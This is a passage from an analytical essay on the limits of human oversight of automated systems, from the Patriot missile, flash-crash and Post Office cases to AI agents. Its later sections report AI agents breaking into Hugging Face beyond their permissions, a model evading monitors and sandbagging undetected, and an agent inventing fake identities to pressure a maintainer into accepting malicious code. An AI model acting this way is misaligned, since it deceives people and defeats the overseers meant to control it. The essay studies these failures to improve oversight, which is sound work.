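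In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence system classified a British jet as an incoming missile. Its American crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. According to a 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, the Army had trained operators to trust the software, so their automation bias was partly learned. The board added that Patriot units had probably observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

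Commanders then told Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby. In April, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), an officer who believed a missile was approaching ordered a crew to make its launchers ready. He took this to be only a preparatory step, but the system was still set to fire automatically. It shot down an American Navy jet, killing the pilot.

Petrov's success is often cited as evidence that a human should always make the final decision, but it is weak evidence. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear attack on a country with such a warning system, so every warning of one has been false. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have a perfect record so far but would be useless in a real attack. Petrov may have had excellent judgement, but one correct call cannot establish it, especially when he thought the odds were even. The Vincennes and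 Patriot cases don't show how often people fail either, because they became famous for their deaths. A fair estimate would require a full list of true and false alarms, including the uneventful ones, and what officers did about each.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Trading programs can react to one another in thousandths of a second. On 6 May 2010, a 20-minute fall in American share prices erased $862 billion, according to Bloomberg data quoted by ForexLive (2010). Most of the value soon returned. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and share trading, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

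The regulators found that a fund manager had used a program to sell E-Minis, contracts whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought these contracts at first and then began selling too. They also traded contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the trading volume and made the fund manager's program sell faster, although few new buyers had appeared.

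Many people were also looking at old prices. For more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes for 1,665 securities arrived at least 5 to 20 seconds late, while its private feeds lagged by an average of 0.008 seconds.

At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, a safeguard triggered when the next trades could set off a chain of automatic sell orders. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure then eased, buying interest rose and prices began to recover, even though the fund manager's program continued selling until 2:51.

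The five-second pause in trading interrupted the loop in which programs reacted to one another, though it was too short for anyone to investigate the market. People had time for that in the minutes that followed, when E-Mini prices were no longer collapsing and traders could check whether their data were right.

### How well trading pauses work

The timing suggests that the pause helped. Slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented that month show the rebound starting at the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, although they warned that five seconds might be too short if major news caused a fall. But low prices might have attracted buyers even without the pause.

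The pause also did not protect individual shares, which had their own shortage of buyers from about 2:45. Some traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices, so some of the recovery came from undoing trades.

Slowing trading on only one exchange may do harm. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved sharply, while its competitors did not. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that this difference made the crash worse. In June 2010, the SEC approved trading pauses that applied to a share on every American exchange at once.

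A longer pause can fail too. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on the first day and again on the fourth, when it closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities then suspended the rule. One explanation is that investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. Pauses therefore seem most useful when machines are reacting to one another in a loop, and less useful when people have a reason to sell and can see the halt coming.

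### Knight Capital

When Knight Capital's software failed on 1 August 2012, the New Jersey trading firm had no automatic stop to protect it. The firm placed millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that, because of a known coding defect, the software that sent out orders could not recognise when it had filled them.

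Knight lost time at each stage of its response. MLex's *SEC fines Knight Capital $12 mln for 2012 trading violations* (2013) notes that Knight's computers sent staff error messages before the market opened, and that the SEC charged the firm with, among other things, ignoring them. Knight's system kept sending orders while engineers looked for the cause. According to the SEC's order, the engineers made the problem worse by removing new software from seven servers where it was working properly.

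Knight also had a tool for monitoring its financial risk. But Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight had not connected the tool to the system that sent orders, so trading did not stop when the firm passed its own limits. The SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed how well its controls worked.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it grew steadily, an automatic stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million, even if nobody yet understood the fault. The stop would have automated only the decision about whether to keep trading, and engineers could then have looked for the cause without losses mounting.

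### Approving an AI agent's requests

People who supervise AI agents often get too many requests to review each one carefully. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked for permission by default before changing files or running commands on a computer. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic describes the problem as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times.

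A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most approval requests are probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may engage more with one large choice than with many small ones, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Many users avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

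Anthropic also measured how often human reviewers catch dangerous commands. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses another AI model to judge each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

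The testers added little to the automated check. The check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the check's. Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published this study when it announced that the check would become the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose. The check did worse on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to working systems.

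The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* argues that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear lack of it. For example, if approval fatigue leads a programmer to stop checking every command, a company that thinks the checks are still happening may give an agent access to systems that it would otherwise block.

### The Hugging Face incident

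The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined during a cybersecurity test, shows how both limits can combine. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. But the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. A person spending 30 seconds on each action would have needed about 147 hours, or 18 working days, to read them all.

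Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company was alerted by its monitoring system, which used language models to separate signs of a real attack from routine activity. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the attack a week after it ended. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
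|---|---|
| May | An internal OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
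| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated a new alert, contacted Hugging Face and connected the attack to its own agents |

Machine speed explains only part of this delay. OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the intrusion began, and its staff had time to stop the test. The company says its incident-response leaders did not yet know about the agents' message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen it in use in May. As in a hidden profile, different people had different pieces of the evidence. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

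An independent researcher in Germany later found another warning sign. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that he found evidence that the agents had used two Hugging Face accounts to probe the company's systems in May, about four months earlier.

No independent party has fully checked how OpenAI responded. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that the outside investigators examined what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their remit did not include OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation.

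OpenAI also says that the automated review it uses in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. It had switched off such safeguards for the test. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the review afterwards on records of a known attack, so the result cannot show whether staff would have acted on its warnings any better than they did in June.

### What the remedies keep and give up

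None of the usual remedies requires people to act as fast as machines. Under each one, people keep their judgement for some decisions and give it up for others.

| Remedy | What people still decide | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause | When and how to restart | The decision to stop |
| Limit on rate or scope | How much harm to risk, before work begins | Judgement of each action within the limit |
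| Delay before an irreversible act | Whether that act goes ahead | Speed when the act is urgent |
| Review of samples | A careful verdict on a few cases | The chance to stop the rest beforehand |

An automatic pause needs something measurable to trigger it. Knight's financial position would have been a good trigger, but a hiring model that wrongly rejects good applicants may produce no unusual numbers. Attackers might also trigger pauses to shut down a service.

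Limits can contain harm that nobody has noticed. American rules already required firms such as Knight to have controls on orders that exceeded preset financial thresholds, as WilmerHale explains. An organisation with many agents has to limit their combined actions as well as each agent's, because 700 agents that may each take ten actions a minute can together take 7,000.

A delay before an irreversible act gives people a real chance to stop it, provided that someone uses the time to check. A bank that holds large transfers for a day, for example, gives customers time to report fraud. The irreversible step is hard to identify in advance. For the Patriot crew in April 2003, it was the order to make the launchers ready.

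Reviewing a sample of decisions instead of all of them gives people more time to think. In an hour, the eight reviewers from the earlier example could spend ten minutes on each of 48 decisions instead of 30 seconds on each of 960. Random samples are good at finding common faults. If a fault affects one decision in 100, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including an example. But a sample of that size will usually miss a rare severe failure, and reviewers tend to find even common faults only after some of the harm has happened.

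These methods can work together. Claude Code's automated check focuses on actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. People then make fewer decisions and have more reason to take each one seriously, but they may never see a dangerous action that the check allowed.

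Slowing down also has disadvantages. A trading firm that pauses alone may lose business to its rivals, which is one reason to apply the same pause to every firm. Defenders who wait can lose to faster attackers. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the July attack in hours instead of days, but the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers.

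An organisation can reduce delays by letting machines act without waiting for a person when a mistake would be easy to undo. For example, a machine might disconnect a suspicious computer immediately, while a person decides whether to erase its files. This does not help when an act is both urgent and irreversible, such as firing at an aircraft that may be about to attack. If the crew of an air-defence battery has only a minute to respond, much of the useful human judgement has to come earlier, when commanders decide where to place the battery, what it may fire at and whether it may fire by itself.

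## What people can check when a system's reasoning is hidden

Time to check a decision helps only if people have something to check it against. If recruiters saw only the shared model's score for each application, they couldn't tell whether the score was correct, even with a week to spend on each one.

### Three sources of opacity

A system may be opaque because someone keeps its workings secret. The vendor of the hiring model, for example, might refuse to tell employers which traits earn a high score. A system may also be too complex to follow. Even if the vendor handed over every number inside the model, recruiters still couldn't work out why one applicant had failed.

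A third source of opacity is a system's own explanation of its decisions, which can be wrong. A model might write that it rejected an applicant for lack of experience when her score depended on how fast she had clicked. This can be harder to deal with than a refusal to explain, because reviewers may not realise that anything is missing. In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell listed secrecy, complexity and people's lack of technical training as sources of opacity, at a time when few systems could write a fluent justification of their own decisions.

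Each kind of opacity can lead different people to make the same mistake. When the reasoning is kept secret, reviewers who see only the same summary all miss what it leaves out. Suppose a system has made a mistake, and each reviewer with the full file has an independent 30% chance of noticing it. Ten such reviewers will catch the mistake 97% of the time. If they all read a summary that omits the crucial fact in one case out of five, they will catch it only about 78% of the time, and even 100 reviewers cannot do better than 80%. But if three of the ten read the full file, the group will catch about 91% of mistakes.

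Complexity has a similar effect. Even when everyone has the full file, reviewers who cannot follow it tend to rely on the same substitutes, such as the vendor's reputation or the system's past record. If the system's output includes a misleading explanation, they may all find it convincing.

An opinion article on Mondaq, a website for professional commentary, claims that people can no longer oversee the most advanced AI agents, so only another machine can follow what they do. The article offers no measurements, and people can also check a result without following every step. A shopkeeper can count the cash in the till without understanding the software that calculates how much should be there. If the two amounts differ, the shopkeeper needs some way to find out which is wrong.

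### The Post Office and Horizon

British postmasters faced this problem for about twenty years. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Postmasters ran these branches under contract, and the Post Office used the contracts to make them repay shortfalls.

According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon was installed that it could show losses that had never happened. Postmasters began to complain almost immediately. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that the data was always accurate and used it to prosecute people until 2013. Courts across the United Kingdom wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and thousands more were held responsible for losses that did not exist. By mid-2025 about 10,000 people were eligible for financial redress.

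Postmasters could see their own accounts, but the Horizon IT system had produced them. In a 2019 judgment included in the documents of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), Mr Justice Fraser rejected an expert witness's claim that postmasters watching their accounts were a key safeguard. A postmaster might remember that a customer had paid once when the screen showed two payments, but other faults left no such clue. Fujitsu and the Post Office also generally did not tell postmasters about known bugs.

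Fujitsu's support staff could see reports from many branches, and one of them wrote in 2006 that a bug "has been around for years". Visiting engineers or the Post Office's own auditors sometimes saw a fault happen and ruled out a mistake by the postmaster, yet Fujitsu still recorded it as user error. People in different jobs had noticed different things, as the diversity claim would predict, but their observations did not change the official explanation.

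Fujitsu kept audit data showing every keystroke in a branch, but the Post Office relied on management reports and did not consult the full data before deciding how to handle a discrepancy. In October 2012, the reports indicated that a postmaster in Lepton had cancelled a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. He paid the money but denied cancelling anything, and brought in a forensic accountant. The audit data showed that he was right. Fraser pointed out that the error would not have emerged if the postmaster had paid without disputing the report.

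The Post Office argued that checking the audit data for every correction would be slow and expensive. Fraser accepted this, but said that the Post Office should have checked the data whenever a postmaster disputed a loss, and certainly before prosecuting anyone. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above an annual allowance, which may have discouraged the Post Office from requesting the data.

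The criminal courts could not easily find the fault. From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. The inquiry estimates only about 7.5% of those prosecuted were acquitted. Many defendants pleaded guilty, so the evidence against them was never tested at trial.

Even an expert could repeat the supplier's mistake. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that the company's staff could change a branch's accounts without the postmaster knowing. Fujitsu's witnesses denied it, and the Post Office's expert accepted their denial and declared Roll wrong. Shortly before the trial, the witnesses conceded that Roll was right. The expert's opinion on this point relied on Fujitsu's witnesses, so it was not independent evidence.

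Enough of the evidence came together only when about 555 claimants brought a group action. Each claimant knew only a small part of the system, but the court could compare their experiences with Fujitsu's internal records and hear from experts on both sides. Fraser found that the Post Office had shown "institutional obstinacy" in refusing to consider that Horizon might be at fault. The inquiry has left a full account of who knew what to later volumes. In May 2026, Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reported that police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution.

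### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Since 2005 it had paid an allowance towards childcare costs. If it found an error, such as a parent paying less than her full share of those costs, it could reclaim the whole allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and underpaid by €200 could therefore owe €10,000. If officials suspected gross negligence, they refused her a personal repayment plan, and she had to pay about €417 a month for two years.

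*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, traces this rigidity to the design of the law. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on legislation, recommended a clause allowing exceptions in extreme cases. The cabinet rejected it, in effect because the benefits department had to operate like a machine.

After a fraud scandal in 2013, the department used software more to choose which applications to check. A model trained on past examples selected suspicious ones, and officials examined them by hand. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the model had discriminated by using nationality. Officials could clear an innocent applicant, but only after the model had selected her for extra demands. Their department was also supposed to recoup €25 million a year in extra checking costs by reducing incorrect payments.

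The model was only part of the problem, because officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents when they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, sometimes without investigating the parents individually. The inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles that used nationality, so its report cannot show how much of the harm came from the model.

Officials at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a severe penalty for parents who had not known the rules. Parents also wrote to the minister. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, but the responsible state secretary at first regarded their case as isolated. Each group of parents, like the postmasters, could show that something had gone wrong for them but not how often it happened.

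Several institutions that might have corrected the policy also relied on the administration's account of it. Parliament repeatedly received incomplete, inaccurate or late information. A senior judge at the Council of State, which hears appeals, testified that the court was "told a different story than actually happened" about how parents could repay (NL Times, *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*, 2023).

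That explains only part of the courts' failure. Until October 2019 they upheld the "all or nothing" approach, under which a small error cost parents their entire allowance. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry found that the courts had helped to apply the law even more harshly than it required. The judges could have known what this was doing to parents, and better information about the software would not have corrected their reading of the law.

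The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), or "blind to people and the law", is the report of a second inquiry. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that digitisation and budget cuts had left people with less help filling in forms, while stricter laws increased the penalties for innocent mistakes. An official who helped with a form might have prevented an error that later reviewers would have punished.

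### When explanations help reviewers

Having a system explain its reasons may not make its answers easier to review. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of product reviews or answer questions from a law school entrance test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the joint results of the people and the AI.

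In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. When a maze was hard, showing the AI's route as an explanation made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, because tracing a route is much easier than finding one. The explanation made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve themselves.

In a meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Giving people explanations or showing them how confident the AI was made no significant difference on average. The researchers suggest that others may want to give these features less attention. But the results varied widely between experiments, and there were too few studies to test whether explanations help only in certain conditions. The average effect of explanations could be near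 zero because some help reviewers and others mislead them.

A simple calculation can reconcile the findings. Let *p* be the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the advice is wrong, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *k* the cost of a check that would reveal the error. Checking is worthwhile if:

*pL* > *k*

Suppose a reviewer thinks 10% of answers are wrong and each wrong answer costs £20. A check is then worth up to £2. If checking means redoing the task, at a cost of £5 in time, the reviewer will accept the advice without checking. If an explanation cuts the cost of checking to £1, the reviewer will check. But if the explanation also sounds so convincing that the reviewer expects only 2% of answers to be wrong, a check seems worth only 40p, and the reviewer will skip it.

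Explanations therefore help when they make errors easy enough to find that this outweighs any extra trust they create. People also need something besides the explanation to check it against. Someone shown a route through a maze can check it against the walls on the page, but a reviewer who reads "Rejected for lack of experience" needs the applicant's CV to check that reason.

### What AI models write about their reasoning

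Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can leave out factors that influenced the answer, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

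Those models are now old, and using a hint takes little reasoning. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued the same year that written reasoning should be more revealing on tasks too hard for a model to do without it, and found that models struggled to hide what they were doing on such tasks. Written reasoning can therefore be useful evidence even if it is an incomplete explanation. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, another 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

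Evidence from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest widely released model, supports that warning. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes avoided detection during sabotage tasks.

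OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary text, which suggests that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But instructions to evade may not explain the whole decline in monitorability. According to the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard tests, including under conditions where nobody tried to change what the monitors could see. The decline appeared across most output lengths, according to the card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

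OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But the difference could also arise if Astra is harder to monitor. Suppose each model misbehaves in 20 tasks out of 1,000, and the monitor catches 80% of the older model's misbehaviour but only 40% of the newer one's. The number of flags would fall from 16 to eight without any improvement in behaviour. The same problem arose with the hospital units that recorded fewer medication errors. OpenAI's other tests suggest a real improvement, but a count of flags is convincing only alongside an estimate of how many problems the monitor misses.

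Future models could be even harder to monitor. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would extend a design used in Astra until people could not read any of a model's reasoning steps. The experts did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. As with trading pauses, a rule for every company would keep the careful ones from losing business to their rivals.

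### The maintainer who refused

A person can sometimes stop an AI agent without seeing any of its reasoning. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge when one agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code, but that maintainer refused.

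The fake identities made it look as if several people had independently agreed. Suppose a maintainer thinks code is as likely to be safe as not, and that each independent reviewer's approval triples the odds that it is safe. Three approvals would raise the odds to 27 to one, but if one agent controls all three accounts, their approvals add nothing. The maintainer did not have to rely on these opinions because the code was available to inspect. A member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious opened it in a secure environment built for that purpose.

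This refusal is a good example of what independent human judgement can do, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. But we can't tell from one refusal how often maintainers refuse. If each has a 95% chance of rejecting such code and an agent tries 50 projects, the chance that at least one will accept it is about 92%.

AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Its own staff learned of the agent's unauthorised behaviour from general security monitoring, not from watching the test. The monitoring flagged unusual internet traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

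The incident was also unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and faulty instructions made some agents believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in only ten of 122 runs, and most of these actions were part of one sustained effort. AISI found no real-world harm from them and does not know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

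### Restoring a check

Unlike most postmasters, the maintainer had evidence that did not depend on the other side's account. Organisations can often provide such evidence by keeping an original record and letting the person who disputes a decision see it. For a hiring decision, the record could include the application and the applicant's game results as well as the score. An applicant may need expert help to interpret these, just as some postmasters would have needed help with audit data.

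Some independent information can enter the system automatically. In 2012 the Post Office began feeding lottery sales data into branch accounts electronically. The value of lottery-related corrections fell below £1 million that year, from £4.5 million in 2011 and £22.8 million in 2007. The value was already falling before 2012, so the new feed did not cause the whole drop, but better data seems to have prevented errors that a person would otherwise have had to correct.

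Outcome audits look at what happened after a decision, so they can reveal problems even if nobody understands how the system works. If accusations of theft rise sharply after a company installs new accounting software, the software may be creating false losses, or it may be finding thefts that the company used to miss. The company cannot tell which from the numbers alone, but the rise is a reason to check the original records.

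An audit also requires someone to record the results. The Post Office kept no figures on how often postmasters successfully challenged its corrections. The Post Office's expert thought the process had worked well for disputed corrections involving the bank Santander, because 77% were upheld. Fraser replied that about one in four should not have been issued. That figure covers only the corrections that postmasters disputed, so an auditor would also need to examine a random sample of the others.

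People who appeal can supply facts that the system never had, but appeals work badly if those people have to prove a fault in a system they cannot inspect. Courts could require the organisation to produce the original record once someone raises a serious dispute. Successful appeals also need to lead to a search for similar cases, which did not happen with Robodebt. The people who hear appeals need the power to question the rule itself. An accurate record would not have helped a Dutch parent who had made a small mistake and lost her whole allowance for it under the law as the courts interpreted it.

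Changing the facts given to a system can reveal discrimination that its own explanation leaves out. Testers might submit the same benefit application twice, with only the nationality changed, and compare the risk scores. But this finds only the influences that someone thinks to test, and it can miss discrimination through something closely related to nationality, such as a postcode.

Such tests are less reliable for capable AI models, which may behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. Astra could hide its abilities when OpenAI told it to, and AISI could not establish when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Testers therefore also need to check samples of what a model does in ordinary use against records that the model did not write and cannot change.
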